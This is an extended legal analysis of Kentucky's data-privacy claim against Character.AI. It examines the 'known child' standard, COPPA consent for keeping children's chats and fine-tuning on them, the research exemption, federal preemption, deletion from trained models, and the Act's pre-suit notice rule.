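The company set its ban on open-ended chat for users under 18 to start on 24 November 2025, more than five weeks before the Data Protection Act took effect. If the ban had worked perfectly, no minor would have had an open-ended conversation with a character while the Act was in force, and the company could argue that the Act had nothing left to regulate.

Children who entered false birthdates and minors who used Stories would still have produced some new data. But minors had probably typed far more during the previous three years, so it matters a great deal whether the Act applies to old chat logs.

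The best argument that Kentucky's privacy law covers what users type is that storing data counts as processing it. If a girl in Louisville wrote a message in 2024 and Character.AI still had it in January 2026, the company was processing it at that time.

Under KRS 446.080, a Kentucky statute is not retroactive unless the legislature expressly makes it so. This protects the company, at least under this Act, for collecting the girl's message in 2024 and for any fine-tuning it finished before 2026. It does not clearly protect the company for keeping the message from 2026 onwards. A new safety rule on storing petrol would apply to cans a garage filled the year before, because the garage is still storing them.

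Another part of the Act gives this reading some support. A controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written comparison of benefits and risks, for several kinds of processing, including any processing of sensitive data. This duty applies only to processing activities "created or generated on or after June 1, 2026". The Act does not limit its duties on consent, security and privacy notices in this way. The Kentucky General Assembly's 2025 amendment, *An Act relating to consumer data privacy*, added exemptions for some medical information and reworded part of the section on assessments, but it kept the June date and did not add a similar one for the other duties.

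This suggests that lawmakers knew how to exempt older activities and chose to do so for only one duty. But the clause is about when an activity happened, not how old the data is, and lawmakers may have wanted to give companies five more months to prepare the paperwork. The clause does not settle whether keeping an old message requires new consent.

The company could also argue that requiring consent for storage alone would be harsh, because every business covered by the Act that held old sensitive data without consent would have broken the law the day it took effect. A judge might doubt that lawmakers intended this. But the governor signed the Act in April 2024, so businesses had almost 21 months to ask for consent or delete data they did not need. Deletion is also a form of processing, but the Act does not restrict what a company does to comply with the law, so businesses could delete old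 data without violating it.

Lawsuits give Character.AI a more specific reason to keep some old chats. The Act does not restrict a controller's ability to prepare for or defend legal claims, and both Kentucky and several families had sued the company. A conversation in which a chatbot allegedly encouraged self-harm could be important evidence for either side. But the company must show that the exemption applies, and it may keep only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate for the litigation. The exemption would justify keeping the chats at issue in a lawsuit much more easily than keeping all Kentucky children's chats.

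None of this would matter if engineers had used a 2024 chat to train a model in February 2026, because that new use would fall after the Act's start date. The state does not allege such a use in the public complaint. In Count III, it refers to the defendants' "ongoing collection and processing" of minors' data, which is broad enough to include storage, but it does not mention the older chats.

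## Which young users count as a "known child"?

Everything the company collects from a "known child" is sensitive data, even a remark about the weather. A user counts as a known child if the user is under 13 and the company knows it. Kentucky will find the company's knowledge much harder to prove than the user's age, because children often lie about their age to get into apps meant for older people.

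The age limit comes from COPPA's definition of "child". The Kentucky General Assembly used "known child" in the definition of sensitive data, in the consent rule and in several exemptions, but never defined "known". The attorney general's consumer guidance, *Rights of Kentuckians under the Kentucky Consumer Data Protection Act*, adds only that the child is "younger than 13 years old". Troutman Pepper Locke describes a known child as an individual under 13, which leaves out the knowledge condition.

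### Three readings of "known"

Lawyers commonly distinguish three standards of knowledge. A company has actual knowledge if it is aware that a user is under 13, for instance because she typed her real birthdate. It shows wilful disregard if it sees strong signs that she is a child and deliberately avoids finding out. It has constructive knowledge if a reasonably careful company would have realised her age, even though this one did not.

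The term "known child" most likely requires actual knowledge that the user is a child. This fits the ordinary meaning of "known", which does not usually cover things a person merely should have noticed. It also fits the consent rule, which requires a company to process a known child's data in accordance with COPPA. COPPA applies to services directed to children, and to other services only if they have actual knowledge that they are collecting a child's information. Under a broader reading of "known child", Kentucky would require a general-audience company to follow a federal law that did not yet apply to it.

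The Act's origins support the same reading. According to *Kentucky Consumer Data Privacy Act*, a guide from the privacy-compliance company TrueVault, Kentucky largely copied Virginia's law as it stood before Virginia amended its provisions on minors' data. Virginia's law also uses "known child" without defining "known". The law firm Akin's *Kentucky Data Protection Act* (2024) lists Connecticut's law as another that closely resembles Kentucky's. Connecticut had already included wilful disregard in its rules on younger teenagers' data in 2022, but Kentucky's lawmakers didn't borrow that wording, though they could have.

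The state's best reply is that the Act uses "actual knowledge" in another provision, under which a company that lawfully passes data to someone who then breaks the Act is not responsible if it lacked "actual knowledge" that the recipient intended to do so. Courts often presume that lawmakers who use two expressions in one statute mean two different things, so "known" might reach further than "actual knowledge". The state could add that KRS 446.080 directs courts to read statutes liberally to promote their objects, and that a narrow reading favours companies that ask the fewest questions about users' ages.

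Other Kentucky bills weaken that reply. In the same 2024 session, the Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to the protection of children using social media* defined a "known minor" as someone a digital service provider "knows to be a minor". The definition evidently used "known" to mean "knows", and it didn't mention what a company should have known.

A 2026 bill called the Kentucky Kid's Code would have added both an actual-knowledge standard and a broader one to the Data Protection Act. The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to data privacy* (2026) defined "knows to be a child" as actual knowledge, including any inference a company had drawn about someone's age. Some duties towards under-18s would have applied more broadly, if a company "knows or should have known" that the user was a minor. The last action listed in the Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 633* (2026)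 is the bill's referral to a House committee on 20 February.

Failed bills are weak evidence of what an earlier law means, because the sponsor may have wanted either to change the Act or only to clarify it. Lawmakers did amend the Act's definitions that spring, in a separate bill with the same title, the Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to data privacy*, which the governor signed on 13 April. They added terms about smart televisions, effective in July 2027, and left "child" and "known child" unchanged.

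The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces COPPA, treats a service as having actual knowledge that a user is a child if it asks for the user's age and receives an answer under 13. In 2014 it accused the review site Yelp of accepting registrations from children whose birthdates showed they were under 13. Yelp paid $450,000 to settle, so no court ruled on the point. The commission's guidance does not require general-audience services to investigate their users' ages, but a service may gain actual knowledge if it monitors users' posts, if a responsible employee sees a child mention her age, or if a parent reports the child's age.

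### Did Character.AI know who the children were?

Two paragraphs of the complaint seem to conflict on whether the defendants know which users are children. In paragraph 32, the Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the defendants track use by age group, "including declared minors and children under 13", which suggests that they do know. In paragraph 113, the state says the company's October 2025 promise to start identifying minors suggests that the defendants "do not know which of its users are minors". The company's lawyers could quote that remark in answer to Count III.

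The state can reconcile the allegation in paragraph 32 with the remark in paragraph 113 because they can describe different children. An eleven-year-old who entered her real birthdate would appear in the company's figures for under-13s, so the company would know her age. Another who claimed to be 25 would be counted as an adult, and the company would not know her real age. Kentucky's court rules also let a party plead inconsistent claims, so the remark need not defeat the allegation.

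But the state does not specify in the public complaint whether the "children under 13" counted in paragraph 32 were able to open accounts. The company's terms of service set a minimum age of 13 in the United States. If the sign-up page turned away anyone who entered a younger age, the figures might count failed attempts to register, and those children would have no chat logs. If the company let them in, or discovered their ages later and left their accounts open, the state would have good evidence of actual knowledge. The company's sign-up records should show which happened.

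National figures do not help, because the total of 2.1 million minors that Constantin gives does not show how many were under 13.

The table shows how the three readings would treat children under 13 in four situations. Wilful disregard is an addition to actual knowledge, so a child who counts as known under the narrowest reading also counts under the other two.

| What the child did | Actual knowledge | Wilful disregard | Constructive knowledge |
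|---|---|---|---|
| Entered her real birthdate and got an account | Known | Known | Known |
| Entered an adult's birthdate, but a parent told the help centre her age | Known, once an employee read the message | Known, even if staff deliberately left it unread | Known |
| Entered an adult's birthdate, but told a character she was in fifth grade | Probably not known | Known only if the company chose not to look | Probably known |
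| Entered an adult's birthdate and gave no other sign | Not known | Not known | Probably not known |

The fifth-grader is the hardest case. Her words are on the company's servers, and the model may have used them to generate a question about her teacher. The company would argue that it does not "know" every fact in millions of private conversations that no employee has read. The state alleges in paragraph 133 that the company analysed those conversations, and could answer that the company cannot ignore their contents only when they reveal a child's age. That answer would be stronger if the company's software extracted ages or school years, but the public complaint does not allege that it did.

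Emails to the help centre are more promising for the state because they reached the company directly. But the company answered the March 2025 user with an automated message, so Kentucky may have to show that an employee read the email. It would also need an email in which the user gave an age under 13. The state calls the child who complained that June a "minor", which could mean a seventeen-year-old.

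The state also alleges, in paragraph 130, that the defendants knew their design would attract children under 13. Characters from *Paw Patrol* and *Sesame Street* make that plausible. But the Act protects data from "a known child", which suggests that a company must know that a particular user is a child, not just that some of its users are. Under COPPA, those characters could help show that a service was directed to children, in which case its operator would not need to know each child's age. Kentucky's definition of sensitive data does not include that alternative test.

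### From typed birthdates to age estimates

Character.AI began adding protections for teenagers in late 2024, but at the time it still relied on birthdates that users typed in, so the protections worked only for teenagers who had told the truth about their age.

On 22 October 2024, the day Sewell Setzer's mother sued, Character.AI said it had changed its models for minors to make sensitive or suggestive replies less likely. It also announced a notice after an hour of continuous use and a pop-up that directed users to a suicide helpline when they typed certain phrases. In December it limited minors to characters that its safety staff had reviewed and stopped them from publishing their own. In March 2025 it introduced Parental Insights, which sent weekly reports to parents. According to a press report that the state cites, a teenager could stop the reports by changing an email address.

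Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators* describes a test of the restrictions on characters. Journalists using accounts with listed ages of 14, 16 and 17 could not open chatbots based on *The Hunger Games* or on real people such as Billie Eilish. They could open all of these chatbots from an adult account. The restrictions therefore worked on declared minors, but a child could avoid them by claiming to be 18.

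On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s, limit it to two hours a day in the meantime, and introduce age assurance to sort users into age brackets (Fortune, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) noted questions about how the company would verify ages.

As a first step, the company built a model to estimate a user's age from the characters they chose to talk to and other data from the app or outside companies, according to techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*. The company planned to run the model on existing and new accounts and move anyone flagged as under 18 to the teenagers' version.

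An adult whom the model had wrongly classified as a minor could appeal through Persona, an age-verification company. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, reported that the user would first submit a selfie, then a government ID if the selfie was inconclusive. Most adults would therefore never have to prove their age, and children would face a check only if the model flagged them.

There is little public evidence of how well this works. In paragraph 113, the state calls the system ineffective "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but cannot yet prove. The state's best evidence is the December 2025 *60 Minutes* investigation, in which researchers logged in with a false age after the company announced its changes. They also clicked past a suicide-help message and kept chatting.

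This shows that people could still gain access by entering a false birthdate. It does not show how often the model identifies children later, because a model that relies on users' behaviour has little data when an account is new. A better test would follow children's accounts for several weeks and count how many the company restricted, as well as how many adults it restricted by mistake.

Character.AI described ending open-ended chat for minors as more conservative than its competitors' policies (quoted in Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). In 2026 it also announced stronger monitoring of conversations, which could protect children from harmful replies but would make it harder for the company to say it had not noticed a user giving her age.

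### Can an age estimate count as knowledge?

Suppose the eleven-year-old in Louisville had claimed to be 19, and the model flagged her as under 18 in November 2025 because she talked mostly to cartoon characters. The company then has a reason to think she is a minor, and has moved her to the teenagers' version because of it. But the company can't tell from the flag alone whether she is under 13. Age brackets would give it more information if one of them covers children under 13.

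Even a model that only flags users under 13 could be wrong about most of the users it flags. Suppose 10,000 of a million users are under 13, and the model correctly flags 80% of them, or 8,000 children. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 990,000 users, that adds 19,800 people. Only about 29% of the 27,800 flagged users would be under 13. The company could make the flags more reliable by requiring stronger evidence, but it would then miss more children.

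With numbers like these, a flag is a reason to check a user's age, but it does not give the company actual knowledge. Restricting the account does not prove knowledge either. A shop assistant who asks everyone who looks under 25 for ID does not know that they are all too young to buy alcohol. But if the company had a reliable sign that the girl was under 13 and chose not to check, the state would have a good case for wilful disregard. If she appealed and sent Persona an identity document with her real birthdate, and Persona passed the date on to the company, the company would have actual knowledge.

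Under the failed Kentucky Kid's Code, a company's age estimate alone could have been enough. The bill counted any age a company had "attributed to or associated with" a user for any purpose, including product development. It also required companies to disregard a user's stated age if they had classified the same person differently for marketing or advertising. The current Act has no such rule, so a company can improve its legal position by not estimating ages. A constructive-knowledge standard would remove that advantage, but would also push companies to analyse every user's conversations for signs that the user is a child.

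It is also unclear whether the rule covers messages a child sent before the company learned her age. The company might have collected two years of the girl's messages while believing she was an adult, then learned her age in November 2025. It could argue that those messages did not come from a "known child" because it did not know her age when she wrote them. The state could reply that the company knew her age by January 2026 and was still storing the messages. The state's reading fits the rule's purpose better, since otherwise a child would lose protection for everything she typed before the company learned her age.

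### The gap between 13 and 17

In Count III, paragraph 137 correctly limits the special rule to "known children under thirteen", but the state's accusation in paragraph 138 concerns "minors'" data and omits both "known" and the age limit. If "minors" means everyone under 18, the Act does not support the accusation for users aged 13 to 17. A judge could save the claim by reading the two paragraphs together and limiting it to children under 13.

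The Data Protection Act did not require Character.AI to treat a sixteen-year-old differently from an adult, though the company's own cut-off of 18 makes it easy to confuse older teenagers with known children. A sixteen-year-old's messages are sensitive only if they fit another category, such as a mental-health diagnosis. In that case the Act requires the "consumer's consent", meaning the teenager's. A parent's power under the Act to see or delete a child's data also ends when the child turns 13.

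The complaint centres on the deaths of Sewell Setzer, 14, and Juliana Peralta, 13. Both were too old for the special rule, so it would not have covered what they typed even if the Act had been in force and the company had known their exact ages.

If a girl gave her real age at 12 and is now 14, the company may still have messages from before and after she turned 13. The Act protects data "collected from a known child". This wording refers to her age when the company collected the data, so the earlier messages probably remain sensitive, though the company could object that she is no longer a child. Her messages from 13 onwards would get no special protection.

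### How other states protect teenagers

Laws in Connecticut, Maryland and New York would each cover some of the users whom Kentucky's special rule leaves out.

Connecticut has protected everyone under 18 since October 2024. A company that knows it has users who are minors, or wilfully disregards that fact, must take reasonable care to avoid a heightened risk of harm to them. The law also restricts selling minors' data or using it for targeted advertising. A company would plainly owe these duties to a fifteen-year-old who had entered her real birthdate.

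Maryland's privacy law sets a lower bar for knowledge than Kentucky's. It treats personal data as sensitive if the company "knows or has reason to know" that the user is under 13, so the fifth-grader with the false birthdate would have a much better chance of protection. The law also bans companies from selling personal data or using it for targeted advertising if they knew or should have known that the user was under 18. It took effect in October 2025 and applies to processing from April 2026.

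New York's Child Data Protection Act, in force since June 2025, keeps a narrow test of knowledge but gives teenagers more control over their data. It applies if a company actually knows that a user is under 18, or if the service is aimed mainly at minors. A company can process the data of a user aged 13 to 17 only with the teenager's informed consent or when strictly necessary for a purpose listed in the law, such as providing a chat the teenager has asked for. Internal business operations are also a listed purpose, but the law excludes research and development from them, so a company would probably need a known fifteen-year-old's consent to use her conversations for fine-tuning.

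## What must a company do before it keeps or trains on a child's chats?

A company covered by the Data Protection Act owes some duties to Kentucky users of all ages. If it knows that a user is under 13, it must also handle the child's data as COPPA requires, which usually means getting a parent's permission before the child types anything to a character.

### Duties to every user

KRS 367.3617, *Limitations on the collection and use of personal data by a controller*, sets out the general duties. A company may collect only personal data that is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes it has disclosed to the user. Its security must suit the volume and nature of the data, so private confessions need stronger protection than a list of favourite characters. It must publish a clear privacy notice covering what kinds of data it processes and why, what it shares and with whom,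 and how users can exercise their rights. It can't charge people more for exercising those rights, and any contract term that waives them is void.

Much depends on how the company words its notice, because the Act measures what is necessary against purposes the company itself chooses. Maryland's privacy law is stricter because it ties collection to what a company needs to provide the product the user requested. In Kentucky, a company that lists "improving our services" among its purposes has more room to keep and study chats than one that lists only "letting you talk to characters".

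The Act also requires a company to get the user's consent before processing data for a new purpose, unless that purpose is reasonably necessary to the disclosed purposes or compatible with them. The Act does not define "compatible". Reading a chat to fix a fault that cuts off replies is plainly compatible with running a chat service. Compatibility is harder to argue if the company uses a girl's account of her parents' divorce to train a model that it also licenses to another business, and its notice never mentioned training.

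This limit is a better fit than the parental-consent rule for Kentucky's accusation that the company "retroactively" turned chats into training material. It protects users of every age, so the state could invoke it for teenagers without showing that their messages were sensitive. But in Count III, the Attorney General relies only on missing parental consent and inadequate disclosures.

For sensitive data, the company must get consent in addition to making disclosures. The Act defines consent as a clear affirmative act showing agreement that is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Continuing to use an app after its privacy policy changes would probably not qualify. When the sensitive data comes from a known child, the company must instead process it as COPPA requires.

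### What COPPA requires, step by step

Congress left most of the details to the Federal Trade Commission, which set them out in its *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)* (2013). The first version took effect in 2000. The latest amendments took effect on 23 June 2025, but companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them. Most of the new requirements were therefore not yet compulsory when Kentucky sued in January 2026, but the basic duties to notify parents and get their consent had applied for more than 25 years.

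The rule covers a child's chats if the company combines what she writes about herself or her parents with an identifier, such as her email address. If the eleven-year-old in Louisville enters her real birthdate, the company may ask for her and her parent's names and email addresses, but only to seek the parent's permission. If the parent doesn't reply within a reasonable time, the company must delete the names and email addresses.

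The company then sends the parent a direct notice. In it, the company must explain what it wants to collect from the girl, how it intends to use the information, and which third parties might receive it. The company must also state that it will collect nothing further without consent, and link to a fuller notice online. A general privacy policy on its website does not replace this notice.

Next comes verifiable parental consent. The method must be reasonably designed to ensure that the person agreeing is the child's parent, and the rule lists several that qualify:

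- The parent signs and returns a form.
- The parent uses a payment card or online payment system that notifies the account holder of each transaction.
- The parent telephones or video-calls trained staff.
- The company checks the parent's government ID against a database, or matches a photo ID to a picture of the parent's face.
- The parent answers multiple-choice questions that a 12-year-old in the household could not reasonably answer.
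- The parent replies to an email or text message, and the company confirms the reply, for example by letter or telephone. This is available only if the company does not disclose the child's information to third parties, apart from those supporting its internal operations.

The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) added the text-message method and removed the requirement to charge the parent's card. The commission hoped the second change would persuade more parents to use the card method. An industry self-regulation programme objected that children under 13 increasingly have their own debit cards. The commission kept the change because the programme had offered no data to support this claim.

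The rule's exceptions to prior consent are too narrow to cover an ongoing conversation with a character. For example, a company may collect a recording of a child's voice to answer a request, but only if it collects no other personal information and deletes the recording immediately afterwards. An audio call linked to the girl's account and chat history would not qualify.

Once parents have agreed, they can ask to see what the company has collected, refuse further use of it, or have it deleted. This would give the Louisville girl's parents much more than Parental Insights, which leaves out the conversations. The company may close the girl's account if her parents refuse further use. It must not make her reveal more than an activity reasonably requires, though that limit is hard to define when the activity is open-ended conversation.

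The company must also keep the information secure under a written programme, put someone in charge of it, and assess the risks at least once a year. Contractors who handle children's information must give written assurances about security.

Finally, the company may keep the information only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purposes for which it collected it. The amended rule expressly bans indefinite retention and requires a written policy that states those purposes, the business need for keeping the information and a timetable for deleting it. For example, the company could keep a child's chats for a fixed period after she last used the app, but not indefinitely in case she came back.

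### Does a parent have to agree to training?

With the 2025 amendments, the commission explained that giving a child's personal information to third parties to train or develop AI is "not integral to the website or online service", so a company must get a parent's separate consent first. The law-firm blog Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA Rule Changes Include AI Training Consent Requirement* (2025) summarised this as a consent requirement for AI training, but the commission was discussing disclosure to other companies. The passage would not apply if Character.AI fine-tuned its own model on its own servers.

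The company would still need a parent's consent, because fine-tuning is a use of the child's information and the rule requires consent before any use. In this case, though, it need not give the parent a separate choice about training. It can describe the chat service and the training in one notice and ask the parent to accept both. If it gets consent only for chatting and later decides to train on the conversations, it must tell the parent and ask again if the change is material, as turning private conversations into training data surely would be.

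The Federal Trade Commission allows a company to keep children's data for several purposes, including product improvement, if its online notice lists them along with the business need and a timetable for deletion. The commission had proposed to stop companies keeping the data for any "secondary purpose", but dropped the phrase as unnecessary after an advertising trade group, the Interactive Advertising Bureau, asked whether product improvement would count as one. The charity Mental Health America had supported the proposal because it expected it to stop platforms using the data to optimise features that harm children's mental health. The final wording gives parents less protection against such use if they have consented to a broadly worded notice.

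The commission has, however, taken action over in-house training. In 2023 it accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely, a practice Amazon had justified partly as a way to improve speech recognition. Amazon settled for $25 million, so no court decided how long a company may keep recordings for that purpose, but the case makes it hard to argue that COPPA doesn't cover training done inside a company.

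### Is fine-tuning exempt as research?

Character.AI's best defence on training is KRS 367.3625, another section of the Kentucky Act. Under that section, the Act's obligations do not restrict a company's ability to collect, use or keep data to "conduct internal research to develop, improve, or repair products, services, or technology". The exception applies to all the Act's obligations, including the duty to follow COPPA for a known child. If fine-tuning is internal research, the company could train on children's chats without breaking the Kentucky Act, even without their parents' consent.

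The state's wording helps the company. In paragraph 133, the Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the defendants used children's conversations for "training and improving" their model, which closely matches the wording of the exemption. Fine-tuning also resembles research in practice, because engineers try a set of examples, measure whether the model's replies get better, and change the examples if they don't.

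But lawmakers exempted "internal research" to improve products, not every step in improving them. The state could argue that comparing two training methods on a small sample is research, while training the model that customers will use on millions of conversations is production. It could also dispute whether the work is "internal", since the company releases the finished model to the public and has licensed its technology to Google. The company could fairly respond to the second point that research to improve a product is of little use if the company cannot sell the improved product.

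The limits on the exemption are a bigger problem for the company. It may process personal data only as far as is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the research, and it must take reasonable measures to reduce foreseeable risks of harm to consumers. It cannot use the data for purposes outside the exemptions unless another part of the Act allows it. The company also bears the burden of proving that it meets all these conditions, so the state would not have to prove that the training was unnecessary.

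The company's case for using a child's messages depends heavily on the purpose. Suppose engineers want a filter that detects when a child is talking about self-harm. Children describe distress differently from adults, so the engineers may need real examples from children, and a few thousand with names removed might be enough. The company would have a good case for the exemption. If the engineers instead fine-tuned the main model on the longest conversations to make characters more engaging, the company would struggle to show that it needed chats from children under 13, because about nine in ten of its US accounts have a declared adult age. Training a character to hold a lonely child's attention could also increase the risk of harm that the company is supposed to reduce.

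New Jersey's privacy law has almost the same research exemption as Kentucky's. In June 2025, the state's regulators proposed that using data to train AI should not count as internal research unless the consumer had affirmatively consented, according to WilmerHale's *New Jersey Announces Proposed Rules under the State's Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2025). The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank run by a law firm, argued in *CIPL Response to Proposed Rules for NJ Data Privacy Act* (2025) that limits on data collection should leave room for data that companies need to make AI models accurate and prevent bias. The proposal lapsed on 2 June 2026 because the state had not adopted it within a year, according to Regulatory Oversight's *New Jersey's Proposed Data Privacy Regulations Have Expired* (2026).

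New Jersey's expired proposal is poor evidence of what Kentucky's lawmakers intended, so it gives little support to either side. Character.AI could argue that New Jersey would not have needed a new rule if the exemption already excluded AI training. Kentucky could reply that the regulators were only clarifying what "research" meant.

The company might also rely on another exemption in the same section, for providing what a consumer, or a known child's parent or guardian, has "specifically requested". This works well for adults, because the company must store their messages for a character to remember them. For a known child, the mention of a parent suggests that the parent has to make the request. If the child's own request were enough, the company could run the whole chat service without asking the parents, and the Act's reference to COPPA would have very little effect.

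The research exemption applies only to the Kentucky Act. A company that qualified for it could still have violated COPPA, but Kentucky has brought no claim under that law.

### Could COPPA block Kentucky's claim?

Count III takes its standard for known children from federal law, so the company could argue that federal law preempts, or displaces, the claim. Under COPPA, a state may not impose liability on an operator's interstate commercial activities in a way that is "inconsistent" with how COPPA treats them. The question is whether a state law is inconsistent if it forbids the same conduct but adds its own penalties or lets different people sue.

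Two federal appeals courts have read this clause narrowly. In 2016, the Third Circuit let families pursue a New Jersey privacy claim against Viacom. The families alleged that Viacom had promised not to collect personal information from children on its Nickelodeon website and then tracked them. The court saw no conflict with COPPA because the claim concerned deceit, which COPPA does not protect.

The Ninth Circuit addressed the point more directly in 2023, in *Jones v. Google*. Families sued under state laws, alleging that Google had tracked children on YouTube for advertising without their parents' consent. Google argued that the families were bypassing COPPA's enforcement system, in which only the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can sue. The court held that state claims may go ahead if they are parallel to COPPA, meaning that the state laws forbid the same conduct. The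 commission had filed a brief supporting that reading.

These decisions do not bind Judge Shepherd, but their reasoning fits Count III well. For a known child, the Kentucky Act requires what COPPA requires, and a company that gets proper parental consent under COPPA satisfies both laws. Kentucky is in one respect better placed than the families who sued Google, because Congress expected state attorneys general to help enforce COPPA and allowed them to sue under it in federal court.

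The state would run a greater risk of conflict with COPPA if it asked for more than COPPA does. If the judge accepted that "known child" includes any child whom a careful company would have recognised as one, Character.AI could be liable in Kentucky for failing to notice an eleven-year-old's age, even though COPPA would not hold a general-audience service responsible for that. The state could answer that the company can obey both laws by being more careful, but the risk of conflict still gives the judge another reason to require actual knowledge.

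State protections for teenagers are less likely to conflict with COPPA, because COPPA does not regulate data from people aged 13 or over. In 2014, the Federal Trade Commission told the Ninth Circuit in a case about Facebook that COPPA does not stop states from protecting teenagers' privacy. The obstacle to Kentucky's claim for older minors is that its own Act has no parental-consent rule for them.

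### One message from three children

Suppose three Kentucky children open accounts on an app similar to Character.AI in July 2026. Each tells a character, "I hate everything about myself," and the company stores what they write. None of them has mentioned a diagnosis. Maya is 12 and gave her real birthdate. Owen is also 12, but he claimed to be 19, and the company has no other sign of his age. Tess is 15 and gave her real birthdate. Character.AI's own rules should keep Maya out altogether and Tess out of open-ended chat, so this example uses a similar app that lets all three chat.

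| Step | Maya, a declared 12-year-old | Owen, 12, who claims to be 19 | Tess, 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | Notify a parent and get verifiable consent | Publish a privacy notice | Publish a privacy notice |
| Keeping the message | Keep it only for the purposes and period in the retention policy | Keep it if this is necessary for, or compatible with, a disclosed purpose | Same as for Owen |
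| Fine-tuning on it | Get the parent's consent to this use, unless the research exemption applies | Get the user's consent if training is neither necessary for nor compatible with a disclosed purpose, unless the research exemption applies | Same as for Owen |
| Security | Follow Kentucky's rule and COPPA's written programme | Follow Kentucky's rule | Follow Kentucky's rule |
| Request to see or delete it | A parent can ask | A parent can ask, but must show that Owen is a child | Tess must ask for herself |

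Maya's case is the simplest. Her age makes her message sensitive, whatever it contains. If the company let her start chatting before a parent agreed, it broke the rule when she sent her first message, even if it never trained on anything she wrote.

The company owes Owen only what it owes an adult, because it does not know that he is a child. His message suggests unhappiness but not a health diagnosis, so it is probably not sensitive. The company would owe him more if his mother wrote to the help centre with his real age and an employee read her email. COPPA's rule applies to a general-audience company with actual knowledge that it is "collecting or maintaining" a child's information. "Maintaining" naturally covers messages already in the chat log, which supports the view that the rule can protect what a child wrote before the company learned his age. The company would have to stop collecting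 more from Owen until a parent consented, and the safest course would be to delete what it already had.

Tess is 15, too old to count as a child under the Act, so it treats her as an adult even though the company knows her age. If she next writes that a doctor has diagnosed her with depression, the company needs her consent to process that message, but her parents have no say.

Privacy law would still let the company help a child in danger. If a child described a plan for suicide, the Kentucky Act would let the company use the message to take immediate steps to protect the child's life. COPPA also lets a company collect a child's and a parent's names and contact details without prior consent to keep the child safe. The company must try to notify the parent and cannot use the details for anything else.

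### Can a company delete a chat from a trained model?

Under the Kentucky Act, a company normally has 45 days to answer a deletion request, and can take another 45 if the request is complex or the company has received many. It may first check that the person asking has the right to do so. If it refuses, it must give its reasons and offer an appeal, which it must decide within 60 days. A person who loses the appeal can complain to the attorney general.

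If Maya's father asks the company to delete her message, the company can remove it from her account and from any training files traceable to her. Removing it from a model already fine-tuned on it is harder, because the model holds no separate copy to erase. The surest remedy is to go back to the version from before the fine-tuning and fine-tune it again without Maya's chats. This costs much less than building a language model from scratch, but doing it for every request would still be expensive. Engineers can also try to adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain text, but it is hard to prove that they have removed every trace.

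The Kentucky Act does not define deletion. COPPA's rule defines deleting personal information as removing it so that the company does not hold it "in retrievable form" and cannot retrieve it in the normal course of business. A company could argue that a model that never repeats Maya's words meets this test. That argument would fail if an ordinary user could get the model to reproduce her message with identifying details. Data Protection Report pointed out that the commission did not explain in 2025 what a company must do when a parent withdraws consent after training, or how the retention limits apply to training data.

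The commission has been tougher on companies that never had consent. In 2022, it accused WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, of collecting data from children under 13 through a weight-loss app without proper parental permission. The settlement required the company to delete the data and destroy any algorithms developed with it. That was a penalty for collecting the data unlawfully, so it does not mean that a company must destroy a model whenever a parent asks it to delete a child's data. But it gives companies a good reason to record which conversations they used to train each version of a model. Without that record, a company might be unable to show that a particular version was trained without children's data.

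### Impact assessments and the 2026 amendment

The duty to write a data protection impact assessment covers processing that began on or after 1 June 2026, so the company did not have to write one when Kentucky sued. A new round of fine-tuning in July 2026 would probably need one. The company would have to weigh the benefits to itself, its users and the public against the risks to users, taking into account any safeguards and users' reasonable expectations. A parent's expectation that nobody would reuse a child's private conversations would count against the training, although the Act does not ban processing whose risks exceed its benefits.

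Processing Maya's message would require an assessment because the message is sensitive data. Processing Owen's and Tess's messages could require one too, because the Act also requires assessments for any processing with a "heightened risk of harm to consumers" and for profiling that carries a foreseeable risk of injury or unfair treatment. A company that analysed which replies kept distressed teenagers talking would struggle to explain why neither category applied. Few other parts of the Act could make a company specifically consider a fifteen-year-old's vulnerability.

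Kentucky's privacy law lets the attorney general demand any assessment relevant to an investigation. Assessments are confidential, so parents cannot get copies through a public-records request. A company can use a similar assessment in Kentucky that it wrote to comply with another law. One assessment can also cover several similar activities, so a chatbot company would not need a new one for every character or conversation.

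From 1 July 2027, House Bill 692, the 2026 amendment on smart televisions, will also require a company to get consent before it collects "automatic content recognition data", a viewing history that a smart television or monitor compiles by identifying the sound or pictures on its screen. The new rule protects viewers of all ages, whatever they watch, but the Kentucky General Assembly did not change the duties that apply to chatbots. A television company will need Tess's consent to record which cartoons she watches, but a chatbot company will still be able to keep her message about hating herself without asking her, as long as this is compatible with a purpose in its privacy notice.

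## Could the attorney general sue a week after the law took effect?

The Data Protection Act requires the attorney general to give a company 30 days' written notice before suing it, and Coleman sued seven days after the Act took effect. Unless he sent a letter in 2025 that counts as notice, he probably brought Count III too early. He could correct that mistake, and the notice rule does not apply to the other four counts.

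### How enforcement is supposed to work

KRS 367.3627, the Kentucky General Assembly's *Enforcement authority of Attorney General* (2024), allows only the attorney general to enforce the Act. Parents cannot sue under the Act over a child's chats, but they can complain to the attorney general's office.

The attorney general's office may demand documents from a company that it believes is violating the Act or is "about to" do so. Before suing, it must tell the company in writing which provisions it alleges "have been or are being violated". The company then has 30 days to fix the violation. If it does so and promises in writing that no more will occur, the attorney general cannot sue it for damages. If it keeps violating the Act or breaks its promise, he can seek up to $7,500 for "each continued violation".

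Suppose Character.AI knew the age of the eleven-year-old in Louisville and kept her chats without asking her parents. To cure the violation, it might delete the chats and close her account, or get her parents' consent. The Act does not define a cure, so it is unclear whether the company would also have to undo any fine-tuning on her messages. The company must correct the violation, so a written promise alone would not be enough.

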